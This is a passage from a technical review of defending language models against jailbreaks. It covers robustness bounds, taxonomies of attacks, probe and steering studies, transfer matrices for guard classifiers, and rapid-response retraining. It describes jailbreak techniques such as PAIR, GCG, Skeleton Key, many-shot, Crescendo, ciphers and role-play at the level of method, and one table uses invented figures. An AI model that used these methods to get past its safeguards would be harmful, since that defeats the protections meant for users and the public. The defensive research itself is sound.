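| Imperfect, unchanging attacker | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| Live attacker | At most L successes in total | At most L successes in total, if one classifier in the class is also right on the new alterations |

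The live setting is the closest to a deployed guard that engineers retrain as attacks appear. But the limit of L assumes that the learner sees every successful attack and updates before the next one, so any that monitoring misses are in addition to L. The theory also doesn't predict when attacks will succeed, so the tenth success may come years after the ninth.

The limit also assumes that one classifier in the class is always right. But the same request for help with a burglary scene may come from a novelist or from a burglar pretending to write fiction, and a guard that reads only the text cannot classify both correctly.

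For a modern guard, L may be far too large to be useful. A model with a billion weights, each stored in 16 bits, can take at most 2^(16 billion) forms, so the halving argument gives a limit of 16 billion mistakes. If a developer only chooses among 1,024 fixed detectors, the limit is ten mistakes, but the developer has to be confident that one of the detectors is right.

### How much worse a classifier does under an unforeseen attack

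A developer who has not seen a new attack may still be able to limit its damage. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, studied a classifier trained against a perturbation set S and then attacked with a larger set T that contains S. They treated the classifier as a feature extractor h, which turns an input into a list of numbers, followed by a final step that turns those numbers into an answer.

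They defined the variation V(h, T) as follows. For each input, take the two versions in T whose features lie furthest apart, and measure the distance between them. The variation is the average of this distance over all inputs. They then proved that

average loss under T − average loss under S ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

Here σ limits how fast the final step's output can change as the features change, and ρ limits how fast the loss can change with that output. If the variation is 0.2, σ is 2 and ρ is 1, the loss under the new attack is at most 0.4 higher.

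The developer cannot measure V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assumed that low variation on S implies low variation on T, for every feature extractor the developer might use. Under this assumption, the developer can limit V(h, T) by adding a penalty on V(h, S) to the training loss. The assumption fails if training uses only unaltered inputs, because the variation on S is then zero regardless of the variation on T. The team proved that the assumption holds for a class of linear feature extractors and standard limits on pixel changes. For neural networks they had only measurements, in which the variation on T stayed below a modest multiple of the variation on S.

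In a 2022 test on CIFAR-10, a network trained against small changes to each pixel classified 2.48% of images correctly when the attacker could also make larger changes, distort shapes or alter colours. Adding the penalty raised this to 12.59% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 82.8% to 72.9%. For a network trained against attacks that limit the total change to an image, the penalty raised accuracy under the same wider range of attacks from 0.33% to 11.77%.

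In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) removed the requirement that T contain S. They proved that the losses under any two attacks differ by at most a constant times the sum of how far each attack can move the classifier's outputs, plus a term for sampling error. They therefore penalized the distance between the classifier's outputs for an unaltered image and for its worst altered version.

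The researchers trained a CIFAR-10 network against attacks with a limit on the total change to an image, then tested it on four kinds of attack. Against the most damaging of the four for each image, accuracy was 31.3% with the penalty and 1.2% without it. In a wider test with twelve attacks, a weaker penalty raised worst-case accuracy only from 0.1% to 5.9%. The penalty also reduced forgetting. When they trained the network further on shape distortions alone, accuracy against the original attack fell from 69.8% to 62.2% with the penalty and from 69.7% to 45.5% without it.

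The 2025 bound does not require alterations to be small, so in principle it could apply to disguised requests. A developer would measure how much a guard's outputs change when someone rewrites a harmful request as a story or encodes it. But the bound may be too loose to help if encoding changes the outputs as much as changing the subject would. The penalty helps only if a guard that is stable across role-play prompts is also stable across encoded ones, and the proofs for pixel changes give no reason to expect this.

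### How many different sources the training data needs

If a guard relies on an accidental feature of its training attacks, such as a stock phrase in role-play prompts, training on data from several sources may help, because a feature that identifies attacks in one source may not do so in another.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a training method based on this idea, which looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every source. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, worked out how many sources the method needs. In their model, some features have the same relationship with the label in every source, while k other features have a relationship with it that varies. If the input is a linear mixture of all these features, the method needs more than k sources. With k or fewer, it generally finds a classifier that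 relies on the varying features and makes fewer errors on the training sources than one that ignores them.

For example, suppose a guard's two accidental features are a stock phrase and message length, with equal noise. In role-play attacks, the phrase has a strength of 1 as a sign of an attack, and length has a strength of 0.5. In encoded attacks, the strengths are 0.5 and 1. The sum of the two features has a strength of 1.5 in both sources, so it looks like a reliable sign. In a third source, attackers avoid the phrase, so the phrase has a strength of −1, length has a strength of 0.5, and the sum is −0.5. Now no combination of the two features works equally well in all three sources, so the method has to discard both.

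With 1,000 accidental features, a developer would need at least 1,001 sources. Collecting more prompts from each source would not lower this number, because the theorem already assumes unlimited data from every source.

The result is worse when the input is a non-linear mixture, as text surely is. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the accidental features on almost all of the training data but uses them on inputs unlike those in training. If a new source is sufficiently different and its accidental features have the opposite correlation with the label, the classifier's error can exceed 97%. Avoiding this would require training sources that roughly cover the range of possible sources, and we could then expect ordinary training to do just as well.

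These are worst cases, and fewer sources can be enough. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two were often sufficient in its experiments, although its theorem requires a number proportional to the feature extractor's parameter count. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes cases where a practical version of the method fails even though two sources contain enough information to identify the stable feature.

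In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) gave a more general answer for sources drawn at random from a larger population. They assumed that one classifier in the class has acceptably low error on every source, and asked how many sources a learner must see to find a classifier that does well on nearly all the others.

The answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, D. This is the size of the largest set of sources that classifiers can divide in every possible way into ones where they do well and ones where they do badly, with a fixed margin between the two. After training on n sources, the share of new sources with too high an error is at most a constant times

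(D log² n + log(1/δ)) / n

with probability 1 − δ. A nearly matching lower bound shows that, in general, little improvement is possible. Leaving out the constant and the log² n factor, D = 5 and δ = 5% give about 160 sources for a failure share of 5%. Giarrusso and colleagues' taxonomy of jailbreaks has only seven attack categories. Even with D = 1, the same rough calculation for seven sources gives a failure share of 57%.

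D can be small even for a complicated class of classifiers. It is 1 if all the sources are similar enough, and it is at most roughly the VC dimension times a factor that depends on the margin.

The bound also requires the learner to choose the classifier whose error on its worst source is lowest. Training on the pooled data can select a different one. Dwork and colleagues compare a classifier that is wrong 30% of the time on every source with one that is never wrong on half the sources and wrong 50% of the time on the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, so a learner that pools the data would choose it.

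For jailbreaks, the least realistic assumption is that new sources come at random from the same population as the old ones. An attacker who studies a guard will look for techniques it fails to stop. Even if these make up only 5% of all techniques, they could account for most of the attacks the guard then faces.

### Bounds for language models

Some recent theory concerns language models directly. In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied whether training a model against short attack strings is enough to defend it against longer ones. In these attacks, a program searches for a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) to add to the end of a harmful request. Longer strings make stronger attacks but take more computation to find during training.

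Their proof concerns a much simpler system, a one-layer linear transformer that solves regression problems from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M further examples and alters each by a limited amount. If training uses M_train altered examples and the later attack uses M_test, the part of the error bound that depends on them is proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴

Doubling the training length therefore offsets a fourfold increase in the attack's length.

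The team then trained five small open language models from 2023 and 2024 on strings of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with strings of up to 120 tokens. When training and testing used the same search method, the attack success rate rose with √M_test / M_train in all five models, with correlations above 0.7. With other search methods, the relationship was weaker and disappeared in some models. In some of those cases, training had already reduced the attacks' success to almost nothing. Training on strings of 20 tokens lowered the success rate of every string attack tested by at least 30%.

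Results differed for two attacks that do not use added strings. DeepInception, which hides a request in nested fiction, succeeded in 76% of attempts on one model and 89% on another before training. After training on 20-token strings, it never succeeded on either model. The same training reduced the success rate of PAIR, in which another language model writes the attack prompts, from 84% to 42% on the first model. Training on longer strings did not reduce PAIR's success rate further, and it was 55% with 50-token strings. Protection can therefore extend to an attack outside the training data, but the string-length formula does not predict when it will.

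*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses a method that alters embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. This needs less compute than searching for tokens. The paper's bound for a simplified transformer becomes looser as the attack grows longer or stronger. The bound also depends on how evenly the model's embedding matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. With two directions and negligible alterations in training, the relevant factor is 2 if the matrix stretches both equally, but about 10,000 if it stretches one ten times as much as the other.

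Neither bound includes the number of training prompts. Fu and colleagues' proof assumes that the model trains on the whole distribution of problems for an unlimited time, so it shows what length the training attacks should be but not how many a developer has to collect.

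## Checking whether a jailbreak category is homogeneous

Thirty role-play jailbreaks can represent their whole attack category only if the attacks in that category share whatever the defence detects. For example, a guard trained on those thirty may learn to recognise an invented persona but miss a harmful request presented as academic research, even though Giarrusso and colleagues place both techniques in one category.

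Whether a category is homogeneous depends on the defence as well as the attacks. A guard that checks the model's answers may receive much the same harmful text whichever disguise the user chose, while a guard that checks prompts has to recognize each disguise. In terms of Dwork and colleagues' bound, a category of dissimilar techniques amounts to several sources, so a developer who samples only one of them has covered only part of the category.

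### How taxonomies draw their lines

Taxonomies group jailbreaks by the supposed cause of the model's failure, by how the attacker produces the prompt, by what the text looks like, or by what the attacker wants. A category that is uniform in one respect can vary widely in another.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an influential early paper, proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. In "competing objectives", the attacker sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, for instance by dictating how the answer must begin. In "mismatched generalization", the attacker writes the request in a form that the model can process but its safety training did not cover, such as a cipher or a rare language. Both categories are very broad. Ciphers and rare languages share a proposed cause but look nothing alike, so a guard trained on one may not detect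 the other.

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 17 attacks into six categories, mainly by how the attacker produces the prompt. Its "feedback-based" category contains attacks that improve a prompt step by step using signals such as a score. It includes both PAIR, whose prompts are fluent, and GCG, whose added strings look like gibberish. A guard that flags improbable text could stop GCG but miss PAIR. The taxonomy also separates prompts that look alike. Jailbreaks that people have posted online form one category, and attacks that automatically mutate such prompts form another.

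Attacks in the same category also varied widely in how often they worked on the 2023 and 2024 models the team tested. In the obfuscation category, average success rates ranged from 16% for a standard text encoding to 63% for a method that substitutes harmless-looking synonyms. Two prompts that put GPT-4 in a supposed developer mode succeeded in 8% and 51% of attempts. These differences suggest that a category may not be homogeneous for a guard, but they don't settle the question, because a weak attack and a strong one may contain the same telltale phrase.

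Attack success rates measured with defences running are more informative. Chu and colleagues found that prompts built from existing jailbreaks were not very diverse and that defences could make them nearly useless. One guard cut the success rate of a mutation-based attack to zero. PAIR and a related attack, which write more varied and natural prompts, still succeeded more than 15% of the time with all eight tested defences running.

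Giarrusso and colleagues group attacks by mechanism, and their categories partly follow Wei and colleagues', with goal conflict corresponding to competing objectives and encoding to mismatched generalization. The largest category, impersonation and fictional scenarios, appears in 696 of the 1,364 dialogues, or 51%. Besides role-play and fictional framing, it covers "benign context framing", in which the user presents the request as research or as a game. Role-play occurs 331 times in attacks that combine techniques, and in 240 of those the model has to play a different AI. A developer who samples from this category without separating its variants would collect many examples of one variant. The 51% figure comes from students attacking one small Italian model in two-hour sessions, so real traffic may be distributed quite differently.

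Other schemes start from what the attacker wants. Giarrusso and colleagues describe a 2024 taxonomy by Rao and colleagues that links techniques to the intent behind them, and many corporate and government frameworks classify attacks by the harm that could follow. In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) object that such labels are too coarse for testing, because an encoded request and a role-play prompt can get the same risk label. Their own taxonomy, written for the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, has four families, eight categories and seventeen narrower mechanisms.

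Even a careful taxonomy doesn't show that the attacks within a category behave alike. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used one with eight categories to choose twelve attacks, including at least one from each category. At least four categories are therefore represented by a single attack. The result for that attack applies to the rest of its category only if the other attacks would have behaved the same way.

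### Annotator agreement and mixed prompts

To test a category, a developer must first decide which prompts belong to it. The best available figures on labelling come from prompt injection, a related attack in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. *AutoPI* (2026) used a language model to label every technique in each text and quote the words that justified each label. The study measures agreement with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels two annotations share divided by the number of different labels that appear in either. If one annotation lists role-play and encoding and the other lists only role-play, the index is 1/2.

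Mean agreement was 0.84 for narrow sub-techniques, 0.90 for techniques and 0.96 for broad classes. Some of this rise is automatic, since two annotations that name different sub-techniques of the same class still agree on the class. Broad categories are easier to label consistently, but their members can differ more. High agreement shows that people or models can apply a category's definition, but it does not show whether a guard trained on one member will recognise the others.

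Annotators can also find a different technique in an attack from the one intended. Of 132 successful test scenarios that the *AutoPI* attacker generated from specific sub-techniques, 97 (73%) received the intended label. A developer who asks a language model to write role-play attacks should check that the output is role-play before using it to represent the technique.

Giarrusso and colleagues labelled their dialogues by hand and do not report agreement between annotators, but they compared GPT-5's labels with their own on 91 successful attacks. GPT-5 recognised 66% of these as jailbreak attempts, and 78% when its instructions included the taxonomy. It was much worse at naming techniques, finding on average 22% of the human labels at the level of the seven categories (26% with the taxonomy) and between 14% and 23% at finer levels. This gap may partly arise because GPT-5 had to name only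 techniques likely to make the model comply in its next answer, while the human labels covered the whole dialogue.

Jailbreak studies often measure how well annotators agree on whether an attack worked, rather than on which technique the attacker used. The usual measure is kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Experts at FAR.AI reached a kappa of 0.80 on whether a response was jailbroken, according to *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), and three annotators reached 0.86 on a similar question in *JailMeter* (2026).

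Prompts that mix techniques are a large part of the labelling problem, and researchers handle them in three ways:

- Giarrusso and colleagues give a dialogue every label that fits. The counts for their seven categories add up to 2,296, or about 1.7 per dialogue.
- Maple and colleagues file each prompt under its dominant mechanism, so that independent annotators reach the same answer, and leave out prompts in which none dominates.
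- Chu and colleagues classify the attack method instead of the individual prompt. An attack that combines an encoding with a dictated opening for the answer counts as obfuscation.

The single-label rule produces cleaner categories than a deployed guard will encounter. Multiple labels describe the attacks better but make homogeneity tests harder to interpret. If a prompt contains both a persona and a cipher, a guard trained on personas may catch it without having learned anything about ciphers. A clean test needs prompts that each use only one technique, and these can be scarce. In Giarrusso and colleagues' data, the technique that most often appears alone does so in only 51 dialogues.

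### Evidence that techniques differ

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested whether successful jailbreaks look alike inside a model. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts on each of five open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. (Those combinations account for 10,500 attempts, so the other 300 may be the requests without any attack.) A separate program judged which attempts obtained a harmful answer.

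The team then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activations whether a jailbreak would succeed. The activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The team tried a linear probe and two kinds of non-linear probe, all on data with equal numbers of successes and failures.

When the training and test data included the same methods, the probes that used all layers of the model were more than 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% accurate on the other two. The team then took the ten most successful methods and tested probes on each one after training them on the other nine. Mean accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70%. Only a few probes exceeded 80%, and many did worse than random guessing.

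Ministral 8B was an exception, as its probes were consistently more accurate on attack methods left out of training. Kirch and colleagues note that this model had no safety fine-tuning. Attacks on it also had a median success rate of 26%, compared with 2% to 10% on the other four models, so its probes had more successful attacks to train on.

These low success rates make some of the results noisy. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best method succeeded in 42 of 300 attempts (14%). A balanced test on that method can therefore have at most 84 prompts, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The error is larger for the less successful methods.

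Part of a probe's accuracy on known methods may also come from recognising the method. For example, one method might succeed 40% of the time and another 4%, each tried on 300 requests. If a researcher balances successes and failures only across the two methods combined, a probe that always predicts success for the first and failure for the second is right about 76% of the time. Recognising the method would not help with an unfamiliar one. If Kirch and colleagues' probes did this, some of the drop in accuracy comes from losing that help rather than from a difference in mechanism.

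Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks rely on different features of the prompt, but they accept that there could be a universal feature too complex for current probes to find.

### Evidence for a shared mechanism

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Understanding Jailbreak Success* by intervening on the model. For each of 26 types of jailbreak, they ran 352 harmful requests through a model with and without the jailbreak, and recorded the activations in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. They called the average difference between the two sets of activations a jailbreak vector, which describes how that type of jailbreak shifts the model's internal state.

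They next reran 20 successful jailbreaks of each effective type, so the baseline success rate was 100%, while subtracting a jailbreak vector from the activations at every token. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length. In a further test, before subtracting each jailbreak vector, they removed the part of it that lies along a "harmfulness direction", which they had obtained by comparing harmful requests with harmless rewrites.

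The table gives the average share of attacks that still succeeded on the four models with the most successful jailbreaks, all from 2023 or early 2024.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Same vector without its harmfulness part | Random vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

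The averages include each vector's effect on its own type, but that is only one of the 12 to 14 types tested on each model. Even the least effective vector left at most 14% of attacks working. The vector from GCG's unreadable strings was as effective as those from ordinary prose. On three Llama models with stronger safety training, the vectors left 0% to 18% of attacks working, compared with 57% to 85% for a random vector. However, few jailbreaks succeeded on these models, and the tests used at most 50 examples per model.

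The random vector is an important control because it stopped about a third of the attacks on the first four models just by disturbing the models. The jailbreak vectors stopped many more attacks. They also resembled each other, with average cosine similarities between 0.49 and 0.66, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are unrelated. A vector for an Italian translation that did not work as a jailbreak was much less similar to the others.

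Most of the shared effect seems to come from making a request look less harmful to the model. Removing the harmfulness component made the vectors much weaker on three of the four models, though they still beat the random vector. On MPT 7B, removing it barely weakened them, so some other shared component must produce the effect there.

Ball and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks and prompts encoded in Base64 or ROT13, and they warn that attacks based on many examples may work differently. Their evidence therefore does not cover some of the techniques most likely to differ from others in their category. Subtracting a jailbreak vector also usually adds some of the harmfulness direction, and adding that direction alone made models refuse harmless questions. On Qwen1.5 14B, where the vectors stopped nearly every attack, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by up to 16 percentage points.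 A strong general push towards refusal would stop many kinds of jailbreak without targeting anything specific to them.

### How both results can be true

Ball and colleagues asked whether undoing the shift caused by one jailbreak also undoes another's, while Kirch and colleagues asked whether the signs that one jailbreak will succeed also predict the success of another. Undoing the shift can work across two jailbreaks even if different signs predict their success.

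In an invented example, a model gives every request an internal harmfulness score and refuses anything above 5. A plain harmful request scores 8. Role-play and ciphers each lower the score by 4 on average, so the model complies with both. Subtracting the role-play vector adds the 4 points back, and the model then refuses the cipher prompt too. But a role-play attempt may fail because the model drops the persona, while a cipher attempt may fail because the model cannot decode the text. A probe trained on role-play attempts could learn to predict success from how firmly the model keeps the persona, which would not help predict whether a cipher attempt succeeds.

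Ball and colleagues' measurements suggest that a probe that reads the harmfulness score itself may not transfer well to every jailbreak method, though in principle it could. They found no clear relationship between how far a type of jailbreak lowered the score and how often it succeeded. Two of the types that lowered it most were not among the most successful, and on Qwen1.5 14B another type that lowered it less succeeded about 96% of the time.

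The studies also used different attacks and had only one model in common, Llama 3.2 3B. The jailbreak vectors worked least well on that model, where 14% of attacks still succeeded on average. Both studies used small open models, so their results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

The two results apply to different defences. Ball and colleagues' result gives some hope that a correction to the model's internal state, fitted on one type of jailbreak, will work on many. Kirch and colleagues' result is a reason for caution about classifiers fitted on known attacks. Neither study tested a guard, which has to separate attacks from harmless messages whether or not the attack would have succeeded, so a developer has to measure directly how well a guard does this.

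### Building a transfer matrix

A transfer matrix records how well a defence trained on each technique performs on every other technique. Each row is a training technique and each column a test technique. A developer can build one as follows:

1. Choose at least three techniques from the category in question and one or more from other categories.
2. Apply every technique to the same harmful requests, as Kirch and colleagues did, to keep the harm categories equal. Use separate requests for training and testing.
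3. Train one guard per technique, with the same number of attacks and the same harmless messages each time. The number should match what the developer expects to collect. If the real defence will also train on generated variants, as Peng and colleagues' did, these guards should too.
4. Set each guard's threshold to give the same false positive rate on a separate set of harmless messages.
5. Test every guard on every technique and enter the detection rates.
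6. Repeat with different training samples to see how much the figures vary by chance.

Each diagonal cell shows how well a guard handles new requests that use the technique it trained on. If that figure is low, the guard has not learned even its own technique, and the rest of its row is weak evidence about homogeneity. If the diagonal figures are high, the developer compares them with the other cells within the category, then compares those cells with the ones that cross category boundaries.

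Transfer between attacks in a homogeneous category is nearly as good as the diagonal. If transfer to other categories is just as good, the guard has found something common to all the attacks, and the category boundary does not matter for this defence. *BASIS* (2026) trained prompt-injection probes on one of six attack types at a time and tested them on all six. Every pair of training and test types had an AUROC of 1.000, so the probe always scored attacks higher than clean inputs. A result this uniform may reflect a feature the attacks truly share or a shortcut in the dataset, such as formatting that only the attacks contain.

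A threshold also may not carry over to unfamiliar attack types, even when the ranking is perfect. The *BASIS* probes typically had a log-loss of 0.15 to 0.27 on these types, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 76% to 86%. A developer who will deploy a guard with a fixed threshold should therefore enter detection rates at that threshold.

False positives need checking as well. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tested how two detectors transferred between jailbreak datasets. One wrongly flagged 47% of harmless inputs on average and missed 17% of attacks, while the other flagged 33% and missed 26%. A matrix that recorded only missed attacks would make the first detector look better.

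Transfer often works better in one direction than the other, so the developer has to fill in both halves of the matrix. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) found this in a matrix whose rows and columns were the models that generated the responses. Its explanation is that detectors trained on responses from weakly aligned models learn more explicit verbal cues, which transfer more easily. The same could happen with jailbreak techniques if one has obvious wording and another has only faint signs.

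Testing a guard trained on all the techniques together cannot replace the matrix, because such a guard can do well on every technique in a category even if training on one does not help with any other. *NeuroTrace* (2026), a study of attacks on image classifiers, trains one detector on a mixture of attacks and tests it on each of them, but does not count this as a test on unseen attacks.

The work grows with the number of techniques. Three techniques and one outsider require four guards and 16 cells, while Kirch and colleagues' 35 methods would require 35 guards and 1,225 cells. This is feasible for guards small enough to train in minutes. For larger guards, a developer can start with the techniques that make up most of a category and those that look least alike.

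### A category that fails

The following figures are invented. A developer wants to know whether a few role-play examples can represent the whole category of impersonation and fictional scenarios. The matrix covers three techniques from that category (role-play, fictional framing and research framing) and one from the persuasion category (citing an authority to justify the request). Each cell gives the detection rate on 200 test prompts at a false positive rate of 1%.

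| Trained on | Role-play | Fictional framing | Research framing | Appeal to authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 94% | 82% | 31% | 24% |
| Fictional framing | 86% | 93% | 38% | 27% |
| Research framing | 28% | 35% | 92% | 78% |
| Appeal to authority | 20% | 26% | 81% | 95% |

All four guards learned their own technique well. The three guards trained on techniques in the category average 93% on their own technique (the diagonal) but only 50% on each other's (the six transfer cells). Transfer between these three techniques and the appeal to authority averages 43%, which is nearly as high. A developer can therefore infer little from the category label about what a guard will recognise.

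Role-play and fictional framing transfer to each other at 82% and 86%, but transfer between either of them and research framing is between 28% and 38%. This difference is not visible in the averages. With 200 prompts per cell, the standard error is at most 3.5 percentage points, so chance variation in the test prompts cannot explain a gap this large. Transfer is much higher between research framing and the appeal to authority, perhaps because both give a respectable reason for the request.

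A single test on the whole category could easily have missed this. If 90% of the test prompts used role-play, 5% fictional framing and 5% research framing, the guard trained on role-play would detect 90% of them. If the shares were 50%, 20% and 30%, the same guard would detect 73%. If an attacker used only research framing, it would detect 31%. MLCommons (2026) similarly warns that the overall accuracy of the automated judges that score jailbreak tests can hide poor accuracy on particular families of attack.

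The simplest remedy is to make research framing its own category, and to collect its examples and report its detection rate separately. The developer doesn't need to explain why the techniques differ to do this. Role-play and fictional framing can stay together, because training on examples of one teaches the defence most of what it needs to detect the other.

The developer can also regroup the techniques by measured transfer. Pairing role-play with fictional framing, and research framing with the appeal to authority, raises average transfer within groups to 82% and lowers it between groups to 29%. If the budget covers examples of only two techniques, the developer should choose one technique from each pair. Two techniques from the original category could both come from the first pair, leaving the second almost uncovered.

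Neither remedy makes the groups interchangeable. A guard trained on role-play still misses 18% of fictional attacks, compared with 6% of new role-play attacks, and a developer who considers 18% too high will need examples of both. If training on one technique works well against the other but not the reverse, it makes sense to collect examples of the first.

Groups chosen from a matrix will tend to fit that matrix better than they fit new data, especially when there are many techniques and therefore many possible groupings. The developer should check the groups on fresh prompts, preferably from a different source, before relying on them. The developer should also repeat the check after changing the guard, since a new guard may detect different features and divide the same attacks in another way.

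## Fitting a defence from a few observed attacks

If the attacks in a group share the feature a guard detects, a developer may be able to fit the guard on only a few of them. In 2024, Peng and colleagues assumed that some new jailbreaks will always get through at first, and measured how well a service can block further attacks of the same kind after observing one or a handful.

### The Rapid Response experiment

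The team built a benchmark, RapidResponseBench, from six jailbreak techniques and a variant of each.

| Technique | How it works | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model writes and refines the prompt | Also translates, misspells or garbles words |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or script to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning to harmful answers instead of refusing | Also dictates how the answer begins |
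| Many-shot jailbreaking | Fills the prompt with sample dialogues in which the model complies | Uses more dialogues |
| Crescendo | Builds up to the request over several turns | Also encodes the user's messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request | Uses Morse code |

They ran each technique on 100 harmful requests to obtain attacks for training, and on 100 others to test the same technique. They tested the variant on 100 more. The target language models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Llama Guard 2, a guard model with 8 billion weights, screened every prompt sent to them.

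In the main test, the defence could learn from one observed attack per technique. A 70-billion-parameter language model summarised how that attack worked and imitated it for a different harmful request, repeating this 1,000 times per technique. Peng and colleagues call this process jailbreak proliferation. They then trained the guard on the resulting 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and an equal number of harmless messages.

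Averaged over the target models, the retrained guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on the six techniques and by 93.6% on the variants. These reductions are relative, so an attack that had worked in 50% of attempts would work in 0.2% after the larger cut and 3.2% after the smaller one.

The larger figure depends on very few successful attacks. Many-shot jailbreaking never worked on GPT-4o, which leaves 17 combinations of technique and model. With one attempt per request for each combination, that makes 1,700 attempts. Even if all of them had succeeded before training, a 99.6% cut would leave only about seven. The guard stopped nearly every attack in this test, but so few successes are not enough to distinguish a 200-fold improvement from a 300-fold one.

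### Five ways to use the same attacks

Peng and colleagues gave the same observed attacks and generated variants to five defences.

| Defence | How it uses the attacks | Performance on the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned guard | Trains the guard's weights on them | Best of the five |
| Text patterns (regular expressions) | A language model writes patterns that match the attacks, and the system blocks any prompt that fits one | Much worse than on known techniques |
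| Embedding classifier | Turns each prompt into a list of numbers and fits a simple linear classifier | Much worse than on known techniques |
| Few-shot guard | Shows the guard the five most similar attacks alongside each new prompt | Smaller loss than for patterns or embeddings |
| Defence prompt | A language model writes a reminder for the system to add after the user's message | Sometimes better than on known techniques |

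On the known techniques, text patterns came closest to matching the fine-tuned guard. With one example per technique, both cut the attack success rate more than 15-fold. But a pattern matches specific wording, so an attacker can often avoid it by rephrasing the prompt. A developer who tested only on known techniques could have chosen text patterns because they are simple and cheap, and discovered this weakness only after release.

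All five defences made the system refuse more harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The fine-tuned guard caused the smallest increase. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from training the guard on harmless WildChat messages, which the original Llama Guard 2 probably had not seen.

### What the generated variants add

To measure how much the imitations helped, the researchers varied their number while keeping the training set the same size. With no imitations, they repeated the one observed attack for each technique. The average attack success rate against the fine-tuned guard, over both tests combined, was 12% with no imitations and about 1.3% with the full number. Text patterns and the embedding classifier improved about twofold. The defence prompt beat both the fine-tuned guard and the text patterns when there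 were no imitations, but it barely improved as their number grew.

The choice of generating model mattered less. The models tested ranged from 8 to 405 billion parameters. Replacing the weakest with the strongest lowered the success rate of attacks on the fine-tuned guard by about 40%, though the rate did not fall steadily as the models got stronger. The other defences improved little.

The guard worked well even though some of the imitations were bad. One imitation of Skeleton Key was a harmless request for instructions on building a warning device for community emergencies, yet it went into the training set as an attack. Each error like this trains the guard to block something harmless.

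### What the result covers

The experiment covers only new requests and variants, the first two of the four degrees of novelty, so it does not measure how the guard would handle unseen attack categories.

Some of the variants also overlap with the guard's training data. The PAIR variant translates and misspells words, as the ReNeLLM training attacks do. The Crescendo variant encodes its messages, and the cipher attacks used in training include other encodings. Both variants therefore combine techniques that appeared separately in training. A guard trained on PAIR alone might protect less well against the PAIR variant, which a developer could check by retraining the guard with one technique at a time.

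Plain many-shot jailbreaking never got past the original guard, so the researchers added text aimed at the guard. The retrained guard may have learned to spot that text instead of the sample dialogues.

Another weakness is that the harmless messages for training and testing both come from WildChat. A guard could do well by learning to treat anything that resembles ordinary WildChat messages as harmless and anything that resembles an attack program's output as harmful. Few WildChat users write in Morse code or ask for a story about a forgetful butler, so a low refusal rate on their messages is weak evidence that the guard would accept harmless requests from users who do.

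Finally, the team fixed all six variants in advance, so the attacks did not respond to the defence. A real attacker would try one after another and keep whichever worked. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who know how the system adapts may design techniques to exploit it.

Later evidence from Sangfor supports the finding on variants. Ming and colleagues tested their guard on attacks they reproduced from published research, none of which the guard had trained on. They measured F1, which is 100 for a perfect guard and falls with missed attacks and false alarms. The update for role-play raised F1 on DeepInception, the nested-fiction attack, from 89 to 98. An update for requests in classical Chinese raised it from 75 to 94 on a published classical Chinese attack, and one for requests disguised as mathematical symbols raised it from 77 to 92 on a published attack of that kind. Each update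 started from at least 30 examples of the technique.

### Demonstrations in place of training

Developers can also put examples into the language model's prompt, which requires no training. Each example, called a demonstration, is a harmful request followed by a refusal.

In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) stored 50,000 plain harmful requests with refusals and added 100 demonstrations of each new attack. When a message arrives, a search model finds up to four stored requests most similar to it and places them, with their refusals, before the message. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

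| Attack | No defence | Fixed demonstrations | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into another language | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |

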